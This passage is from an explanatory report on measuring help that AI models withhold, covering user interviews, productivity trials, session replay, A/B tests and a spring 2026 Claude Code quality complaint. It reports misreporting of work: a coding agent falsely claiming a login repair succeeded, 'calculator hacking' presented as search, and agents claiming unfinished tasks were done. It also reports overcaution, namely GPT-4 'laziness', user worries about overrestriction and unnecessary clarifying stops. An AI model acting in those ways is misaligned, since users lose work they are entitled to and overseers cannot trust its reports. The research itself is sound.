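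The interviewer should ask for the last failure, not the worst one, because people remember spectacular failures long after they have forgotten ordinary ones. The interviewer should avoid words such as "refused" or "lazy" until the participant uses them. If someone can't think of a failure, skipping to question 6 is better than pressing them for one.

The artefacts that participants share matter more than their accounts of what happened. In the login case, the programmer's finished repair shows that the bug was in a different file, and it gives a later judge a correct answer to compare with the model's. The answer to question 5 might show that the programmer knew about a recent change to the session code that appeared nowhere in the files, in which case the agent may have done as well as anyone could have with the information it had. Some participants won't be able to share their employer's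 code, but they can usually read out the version number and the effort setting.

### What Anthropic's interviews found

Anthropic has used Claude to interview far more people than a human team could. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, drafts questions from a research goal, and staff edit them. It then interviews each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. Researchers analyse the transcripts with help from other models.

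In the first test, published in December 2025, Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdworking platforms and used the tool to interview them. The group included 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, all of whom had a main job other than crowdworking. The interviews covered how they used AI, how much they trusted it and what stopped them from using it more.

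The scientists had the clearest unmet needs. Almost all of them (91%) wanted more help from AI in their research, and many wanted it to suggest hypotheses or criticise experimental designs, but they mostly used it for literature reviews, code and writing. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of their interviews, while technical limitations came up in 27%. One mathematician said that checking the output took as long as doing the work.

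This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the models could have met it. A scientist who chose not to use a 2025 model to generate hypotheses may have judged its ability correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a scientist who hasn't tried again may be missing out on useful help.

The interviews also found obstacles unrelated to the model. Some lawyers, accountants and healthcare workers weren't allowed to use AI at work, and expected to automate many tasks once the rules changed. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker kept quiet about their methods after a colleague said they hated AI. An investigator with only logs could easily mistake these people for users with nothing to ask.

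The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was much larger. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to an interview through a pop-up, provided they had signed up at least two weeks earlier. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Three of the questions bear on unmet needs:

- If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
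- Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?
- Are there ways AI could develop that would go against your vision or values?

When asked whether AI had taken such a step, 81% of respondents said yes. Claude classified the answers and put 18.9% under "AI hasn't delivered". That category combines unreliable answers with things no chatbot can do, such as cleaning the windows and emptying the dishwasher, which one German respondent wanted from AI. The 18.9% therefore isn't the share of people from whom a model withheld help.

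Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%. Another 11.7%, about 9,400 people, worried about "overrestriction", which includes excessive safety measures and the blocking of legitimate uses. Some of them must have had a particular refusal in mind, but the question was about how AI might develop, so the figure also includes people who feared future restrictions and had never experienced one. Anthropic separated experience from expectation for unreliability, and 79% of those who discussed it as a harm had experienced it themselves. It did the same for four other harms, but not for overrestriction. If the interviewer had asked each of these 9,400 people when they last experienced overrestriction, Anthropic might have collected thousands of cases to investigate.

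Anthropic acknowledges that the participants already found Claude valuable enough to keep using it, and that asking for a positive vision first may have influenced the rest of the interview. Participants also talked about AI in general, not only Claude. The study is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but not for estimating failure rates.

### How far to trust what people say

The December interviews differed from Anthropic's logs on how people work with AI. Of the professionals interviewed, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning they worked on tasks together with it, and 35% as automation. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the split was 47% augmentation and 49% automation. Some professionals may have overstated their own part in the work. Their descriptions may also have been accurate, since a writer who copies out Claude's draft and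 spends an hour rewriting it is collaborating, but the log contains only the request and Claude's draft. The two samples also contained different people, which could explain some of the difference.

A randomised trial gives a cleaner test. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in working time:

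$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The slowdown no longer holds. METR, which had run the trial, began another with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. A negative figure means that AI saved time.

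| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR (2026) thinks its design probably understated the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining. It concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence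 of how much.

Other evidence also points to a large change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note that gives a personal opinion, Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. That is a strong assumption, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

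The developers in 2025 reported how long they worked on each task, and the researchers relied on those reports to measure the slowdown. But the developers misjudged how long the work would have taken otherwise. Answering "Would the model have managed this with more thinking time?" requires the same kind of judgment, so an interviewer should ask what happened and leave the comparison to a test.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 gives further reason for caution. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be true if, for example, AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly needs one. METR also examined the seven people who had put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions.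 It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is some reason to doubt what respondents recalled.

Users can also be right about their own work but miss problems it causes for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. In the login case, the colleague who rejected the repair on Monday may be better to interview than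 the programmer who requested it.

### When users called GPT-4 lazy

Complaints can still reveal a problem before anyone has measured it. In November and December 2023, some developers complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become lazy in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5*, the model was writing incomplete code. A programmer who asked for a whole file might get the first part and a comment marking where the rest should go.

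On 8 December OpenAI's ChatGPT account, ChatGPTapp (2023), acknowledged the feedback. It said that OpenAI hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that the company was looking into a fix. Some users were baffled that a model could behave differently if nobody had changed it. In a further post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, OpenAI explained that it didn't mean the model had changed itself. It said that differences in behaviour can be subtle, and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice if only some prompts are worse.

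OpenAI's statement and the complaints are compatible. The update of 11 November could have caused the trouble, and users could have taken a few weeks to notice. Users could also have started asking for longer programs, much as changing requests apparently raised the refusal rate in Kireyev's data from the same winter. And once "lazy GPT-4" had become a popular complaint, people probably noticed short answers that they would have ignored in October.

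On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced in *New embedding models and API updates* a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo for developers. The company said this version would complete tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was meant to reduce cases of "laziness" where the model didn't finish a task. Nagpaul (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* that OpenAI's chief executive announced an improvement in ChatGPT as well in February.

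OpenAI therefore confirmed that its model sometimes left work unfinished, and that it had tried to fix this. In these statements it didn't say how often this happened, whether it had become more common, or why. The users were right that there was a problem, but their claim that it got worse remains unproven. Dated examples would have helped to test that claim. If 50 users had kept a request from October along with GPT-4's answer, anyone could have sent the same requests again in December and compared the number of unfinished files.

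### Capability that people leave unused

Users don't complain about missing help they never thought to ask for. To find these unmade requests, developers have compared heavy users with light ones, and experienced users with beginners.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. It measures this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while thinking before it answers. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Even among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

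OpenAI's *From assistance to execution*, published in August 2026, makes a similar comparison between companies. The top 10% of business customers generated 8.3 times as much output per active user in June as typical customers did, up from 2.6 times in January. This gap is partly built into the method, since OpenAI ranks companies by output per user and then compares them on the same measure. The growth since January is real, but it doesn't necessarily mean typical companies are falling behind in useful work. Agents write far more text than chat assistants, and by June Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 64% of the combined output.

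People can also use a model heavily without using it well. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for equating reasoning tokens with productivity, and points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. Someone who asks for pasta recipes needs few reasoning tokens and may be getting everything they want. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy.

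In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans suggests a less flattering explanation, that the product doesn't suit most people. In 2025, 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, or under three a day. Evans doubts that a better model would change this for someone who can't think of anything to ask, and thinks it at least as likely that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they do. If so, the loss may be real, but the remedy would be different software around the model.

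The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

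The study's main argument that models could handle more autonomy is that their longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, these stretches nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users' growing trust is a plausible part of it, but Anthropic was also improving the software every day. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, which shows how much it depends on who is using the product.

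The model also limits its own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic considers this behavior a useful safety property. It also admits that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and those would count as held-back help.

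Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined what users brought to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. "Verified success" means the user achieved their aim and there is hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

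| | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per prompt | about 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The success and abandonment figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. So a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't ask these users whether they got what they wanted, or see whether anyone used the code.

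If the difference is real, the same models do much more for people who know what to ask for. Having an expert rewrite the novice's request might double the success rate, but the expert would be supplying knowledge that the novice didn't have. A fairer way to test whether the agent is holding back is to have it ask the novice three good questions before it starts. If the success rate then rises, the original setup left ability unused, and Anthropic could fix that in the product.

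### Good reasons to use a model less

Some people are right to hold an agent back. When Anthropic classified the reasons people interrupted agents, the most common (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which the agent would otherwise have gone without. Another 7% of interruptions came from people who already had enough help to continue by themselves.

Supervision can also be worth the time in sessions where nothing goes wrong. Suppose approving each action takes a programmer 10 minutes per session, and in one session out of 200 the agent would otherwise do something that takes 40 hours to repair. Those repairs would average 12 minutes per session, so checking is worthwhile if the programmer would notice the bad action, though many might not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and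 Anthropic suspects that many click without reading. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly what we would expect from careful users too, but it does mean that manual approval was never a reliable measure of supervision.

The same announcement included a change that disrupts the trend in automatic approval. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where a classifier reviews actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. An analyst comparing July with September would find a big rise in autonomy even if users had not become more trusting.

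A trend can also appear just because some users leave. Suppose 1,000 people start using a coding agent, and 200 of them approve everything automatically from the first day while the other 800 never do. If 160 of the 200 reach their 750th session, but only 240 of the 800 do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The rise in Claude Code may instead reflect growing trust. Following the same people over time would distinguish the two explanations.

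People missing from a study can bias it in either direction. METR's second trial lost developers who liked AI too much to work without it. Studies of active users miss those who gave up, and the novices who abandoned their sessions in Claude Code are probably among the first to quit. The programmer whose login repair failed three times may have cancelled the subscription, so no pop-up interview would reach them. An AI developer could invite people with lapsed accounts to an interview, and an outside researcher could recruit from the general public rather than a product's users.

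A diary can then separate tasks that people were right to keep from those worth testing. Suppose 50 programmers record 1,000 tasks in a week, including 400 that they did without the model, and give a reason for each:

| Reason for not asking | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Quicker by hand | 150 |
| Confidential data or an employer's rule | 90 |
| A similar request had failed before | 70 |
| It didn't occur to them | 50 |
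| They wanted to do it themselves | 40 |

The 40 tasks that people wanted to do themselves need no investigation, and the 90 that rules kept from the model are a matter for the employer. The investigator should test a sample of the 150 "quicker by hand" tasks, because people are bad at judging which way is quicker. The best candidates are the 120 tasks where an earlier request failed or the programmer never thought to ask. For each, the programmer can write the request they would have sent and provide the files as they were before the work began.

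## Testing whether the model could have done better

If a programmer has written out a request and kept the original files, it is nearly ready to test. Requests found in a log take more preparation. In either case, a replay has six steps:

1. Sample requests with and without warning signs.
2. Get the user's permission, or build a synthetic copy that poses the same problem without the user's data.
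3. Restore the conversation, files, tools and settings that the model had.
4. Run the request under the original settings, and then with one thing changed.
5. Repeat both kinds of run several times.
6. Grade the results without knowing which setup produced them.

For the login-token repair, the investigator could run the agent ten times at the original effort and ten times at high effort, then give a grader the 20 repairs in random order. The grader should see only the finished code and its test results, because long reasoning would reveal which runs were high-effort. The investigator should also set the grading criteria before running the agent. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes a list of weighted goals for each task before any new agent attempts it, so nobody can fit the criteria to an answer.

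### Restoring the session

Using only conversations from people who have given permission narrows the sample. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out enterprise customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so its sample probably misses a lot of professional work.

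Synthetic copies avoid this problem but tend to be unrealistic. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated and real conversations with customer-service agents. Users wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. An investigator can check a set of copies by running the original setup on them. If the agent fails much less often than it did on the real requests, the copies are too easy.

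Old software environments can be impossible to restore. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Meta in *REAP*, where some command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days and the code-search service indexes only recent code. So they take today's code, undo the change the developer accepted, and give the agent the original request. They also discard requests that mention the accepted change by its number, because the agent could look up the answer.

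The user's later messages cause another problem when a session is replayed with a new agent, because they respond to what the original agent did. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, give the example of a user who complains that an agent saved a change to the project too early. If the new agent hasn't done that, the complaint makes no sense. Their system extracts what the user wanted and what prompted each request, and a model then writes replies that fit the new agent's actions. On 89 real sessions, these replies scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, slightly higher than the best rival system. But in 52% of replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real one never requested, which could make an agent look better or worse than it was.

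Many sessions are short enough to avoid this difficulty. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers, and only 33% contained three or more user messages.

For longer sessions, the investigator must choose where to restart. OpenAI keeps everything up to one of the user's messages and regenerates only the next answer. If the agent went wrong on its third turn and the replay starts at the tenth, extra effort may come too late. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found that small coding models shown their own failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh. Larger models may repeat their failed attempts less often, but it is sensible to also replay from before the first mistake.

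### Why failures often succeed the second time

Suppose an investigator collects 1,000 failed answers and reruns each request twice, once under the original settings and once at higher effort. 400 reruns succeed under the original settings, and 550 succeed at higher effort. Only the extra 150 successes are evidence about effort, because rerunning the requests produced 400 without any change in settings.

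This happens because the investigator selected the failures. Let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a request, which varies between requests. Among requests that failed once, the expected share that succeed on an identical rerun is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all the requests, including those that succeeded. For example, the 1,000 failures might come from 1,800 requests, of which the model never solves 200 and solves the other 1,600 half the time. It fails on all 200 of the impossible requests and on 800 of the rest. When the investigator reruns these 1,000 failures, half of the 800 succeed, which gives the 400.

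This is regression to the mean. If the 800 original successes were also rerun, 400 of them would fail, so the total would still be 800 successes out of 1,800. An investigator who looked only at the 1,000 failures would see 40% of them succeed, even though the change had no effect.

The same agent can get meaningfully different results when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero didn't remove the variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), across five identical runs, 16 of 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others, 15 passed every time, and one failed every time.

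Verma's experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of a set of short programming tasks on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, it solved 74.9% when it started again from the original request each time, but only 68.8% when it was given the test output from each failure. The feedback made the retries less effective, but a comparison with the first attempt alone would have credited it with a gain of 12.2 points. This disadvantage disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the much larger models in current products, but tests of those models still need plain retries as the comparison.

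With one run per request at each setting, the extra 150 also has a margin of error of about 43, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 107 to 193. The investigator can't tell which 150 requests benefited, because some of the 550 would have succeeded without the extra effort.

Repeated runs help identify individual cases. If a request succeeds in two of ten runs at the original effort and eight of ten at high effort, effort probably made a difference. But among 800 requests with an even chance of success under both settings, about five would show a gap at least that large in favour of high effort by luck. The investigator should confirm the cases with the largest gaps using new runs, because choosing them for their gaps is another form of selection.

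Detecting a small average gain takes many more runs than detecting a large one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that, on their 500 tasks, it takes about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

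### What a gain would show

The replay can change several things, and a gain means something different for each.

| Change | What a gain suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning effort | The model could do better with more thinking | A second ordinary attempt would have helped as much |
| Different system prompt | The old instructions held back better work | The new prompt contains information the model lacked |
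| Safeguard switched off | The block or fallback cost the user help | The developer's rules forbid that help |
| Several attempts | The model succeeds some of the time | Some answers passed the check by luck |
| Further training | The ability was there but hard to bring out | The training taught the model the task |
| Another model | The request was solvable | The other model is more capable |

High effort should be compared with ordinary reruns that use the same amount of computing, which means two reruns if high effort uses twice as much as the original setting. With the 1,000 failures above, two reruns would solve three-quarters of the 800 solvable requests, or 600, which is more than the 550 that high effort solved. The reruns help only if something can recognise the successful attempt, such as a test the agent can run.

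In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) compared several changes across 90 independent runs. Each run built the same web application from one specification and was scored against a fixed list of 14 criteria. More reasoning effort improved first-try reliability, but access to extra tools did not. The study is observational and covers only one application, so the result may not carry over to repairing somebody else's code.

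The effect of changing the prompt or harness can depend heavily on the rest of the setup. Jha and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with files that developers had written about the company's codebase. The files raised the success rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness but didn't improve it in a more advanced one, which already had better search and checking tools. An investigator can find which instruction in the system prompt affects performance by removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

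Usually only the developer can switch off a safeguard, and it should do so in an isolated environment on requests that reviewers have already judged to be allowed. If the safeguard triggers a fallback to another model, the test compares that model's answer with the one the original model would have given.

Running the model several times on the same task shows how often it succeeds, which matters when the product could make those attempts itself. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A user who gets one attempt therefore misses solutions that the model can sometimes produce.

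Improvement after further training is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent's success on login tests rises from 40% to 60% after it trains on 50 examples of finished repairs in unrelated programs. Those examples can hardly have taught it how login tokens work, so it probably had the ability already. The same rise after 50,000 login repairs would be much weaker evidence that it did. If another model succeeds, that shows only that the request contained enough information, though other models can also help by auditing the original one.

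### Requests that nobody complained about

An investigator who replays only flagged requests will miss every shortfall that produced no warning sign. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 coding sessions have warning signs, and rerunning sessions at high effort rather than the original effort raises the success rate by 15 percentage points in the flagged group and 4 points in the other 9,000. High effort would then produce 150 more successes among the flagged sessions and 360 more among the rest, so most of the withheld help would be in sessions the investigator never replayed.

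Finding the smaller effect takes a larger sample. If the unflagged sessions succeed 85% of the time at the original effort, replaying 300 of them once at each setting gives a margin of error of about five points, which is too wide to detect a four-point gain. Replaying 2,000 reduces the margin to about two points. When combining the groups, the investigator must weight each by its share of real traffic, or the flagged sessions will dominate the estimate.

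Testing on unflagged sessions also shows whether higher effort makes answers worse. An agent working with higher effort might rewrite code that was already fine, and a sample of failures would rarely show this because it contains few good answers.

A random sample can also show whether the replay environment matches the real one. If 70% of the original answers succeeded but 80% of reruns succeed under the original settings, the replay environment is probably easier. If the investigator reran only failures, they couldn't distinguish an easier environment from regression to the mean.

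### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI has run the largest published test of replay. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and used replays to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the 20 categories of misbehaviour covered forbidden content and conduct such as lying about tools. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been predicted as 15.

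OpenAI compared replay with its "challenging prompts", real requests that earlier models handled badly. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. For forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Regression to the mean may be one reason, since a new model can look better on its predecessors' failures without being better overall.

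Across all 20 categories, replay's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what the model had done in production. Differences between the two environments caused most of the largest errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that without these differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is a good reason to always include a rerun under the original settings. But OpenAI was measuring misbehaviour, and nobody has published a replay of this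 size that measures how much more help a model could have given.

Outside researchers can try a similar method on public chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) regenerated the last answer in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. For recent models, their estimates of misbehaviour rates were typically within about a factor of three of OpenAI's production rates. The estimates were far less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. One of these is misrepresenting completed work, as the agent did when it reported a successful login repair.

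Several groups have instead built coding benchmarks from real sessions. Wu and colleagues got 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, just under 1%. Each task needed public code they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could check. Jha and colleagues built 132 tasks from requests at Meta, and five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 tasks from public projects. The best combination of model and harness solved 39.3% on a single attempt, and switching the harness changed the same model's score by up to 8.4 points.

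These benchmarks are better suited to comparing agents than to finding held-back capability, because their filters favour finished work. Jha and colleagues include only requests that led to accepted code, so a programmer who gave up on the agent after three bad repairs would not appear. A benchmark for held-back capability would need to keep abandoned sessions and find another source of correct answers, such as the repair the programmer eventually wrote by hand.

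A rebuilt task can also give the agent more information than the original request did. In 87.6% of the tasks built by Lu and colleagues, the description relies on requirements that the user added, clarified or changed later. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but success with the full description may show only that the user's first message was incomplete. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) has a similar problem, because it uses people's follow-up messages as grading criteria.

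### Randomised experiments in the product

Replay is least reliable for long agent sessions. A session may depend on hundreds of tool calls, and by the time anyone investigates, the files and websites involved have changed. OpenAI has tried having a second model simulate the tools, using the original session and a copy of the code. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the original session helps the simulation less when the new run takes a different path, as a better attempt often would.

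A randomised experiment avoids the reconstruction because each session runs in its real environment. The company randomly assigns users to settings, such as medium or high effort, and compares all their later sessions, not only the failures. If the high-effort group completes more repairs, by a larger margin than chance would explain, the setting caused the difference. The company should compare the groups as assigned, even if some users change their setting, because those users may have unusually hard work.

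These experiments need a lot of users. A common approximation for the number in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual success rate and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With one session per user and a success rate of 70%, detecting a three-point gain takes about 3,700 users per group, and a one-point gain takes about 34,000. Jha and colleagues report that such experiments take weeks at Meta and may give some users a worse product in the meantime. The result is also an average, so it can't show whether the agent could have fixed a particular login test.

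Cursor uses both approaches. Its internal benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from real sessions and, according to Epoch AI, tests each model at several effort levels. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor built the benchmark because public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' opinions of the models. One task consists only of an error report and the word "fix". TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor also runs controlled experiments with live users to catch differences between automatic scores and developers' satisfaction.

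### When one group gets less

An experiment is easiest to justify when the company doesn't know which setting is better for users. Higher effort takes longer and uses more of a user's allowance, so a programmer in the medium-effort group isn't necessarily worse off. An experiment is harder to justify when the company expects one group to get worse answers and mainly wants to know how many people will notice.

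AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* describes an experiment that a developer found in the Claude Code software. The experiment compared four versions of the feature that outlines a plan before the agent writes code, each showing users less than the one before. The article's complaint is that customers paying up to $200 a month weren't told. Showing less doesn't prove that users got less help, since a shorter plan might be easier to read. But people who don't know about an experiment can't avoid it when they have important work to do, and they may waste hours looking for a fault in their own setup.

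Experiments with access can cause confusion too. In April 2026, Anthropic's pricing page showed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20-a-month plan. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's head of growth later described this as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) criticised how the company communicated the change, since the public pages had changed for everyone.

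The simplest way to reduce the harm is to test improvements instead of cuts. One group keeps the current default and the other gets more effort at the company's expense, so nobody gets less than they would have without the experiment. If the company has to test a reduction, it should ask for volunteers, let them switch back at any time, and end the test once the harm is clear. Volunteers may differ from other users, but accepting that is better than secretly giving paying customers a version the company expects to be worse.

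### When nothing helps

If no change improves the answer, the model may lack the ability, or the investigator may not have found the right setup. How much repeated failure shows also depends on the number of runs. If an agent fails in all 20 runs, its true success rate under that setup could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all 300 runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

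Three runs show very little about whether a model could have done better. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. A different model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which the paper treats as a consistent failure. But a model that does well in 30% of runs would do badly in all three about a third of the time.

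The test can also be broken. Verma found that with randomness turned off, a model produced the same program on every retry, so the retries couldn't have helped. Investigators should include some requests whose answers they already know improve with the change being tested. If high effort, for example, doesn't improve those answers either, they should check that the setting reached the model.

A report of a null result should therefore list the setups tried, the number of runs and the largest improvement the test could have missed. "No success in 20 runs at high effort with the whole codebase" is more useful than "the agent can't repair login tests". The investigator should also keep the files and try again when better tools appear, using the same model if it is still available, because if only a newer model succeeds, the older one may never have had the ability.

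## The Claude Code investigation of spring 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic and customers of its product Claude Code separately investigated the same drop in quality. The customers had detailed logs of their own work but could only guess at Anthropic's settings. Anthropic, which knew the settings, couldn't at first reproduce the problems they reported, but it eventually found three faults. However, the customers' logs show a change that began before any of those faults.

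### The complaint and the logs behind it

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796, a public bug report on Claude Code's GitHub page. In the title, she called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since updates in February. She posted as stellaraccident, an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects to her through a LinkedIn post. According to ai-suka (2026), the issue first listed four symptoms: the agent ignored instructions, offered "simplest fixes" that were wrong, did the opposite of what people asked, and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. A long statistical analysis followed in a comment.

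News stories mostly credit the analysis to Laurenzo, but the logs belonged to Ben Vanik, who works with her on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI models. Vanik posted the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), under the username benvanik. He wrote that Claude, in this case Opus 4.6, had produced it from his data. Laurenzo took the report to Anthropic. The data therefore seem to cover one very heavy user on four related projects, and can't show how common the problem was.

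The report gives detailed data on one user, drawn from 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command, and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are passages of reasoning the model writes before and between actions.

### What the report counted

The report divides the two months into a good period, a transition, a degraded period and a late period.

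| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | |
| Edits without a recent read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

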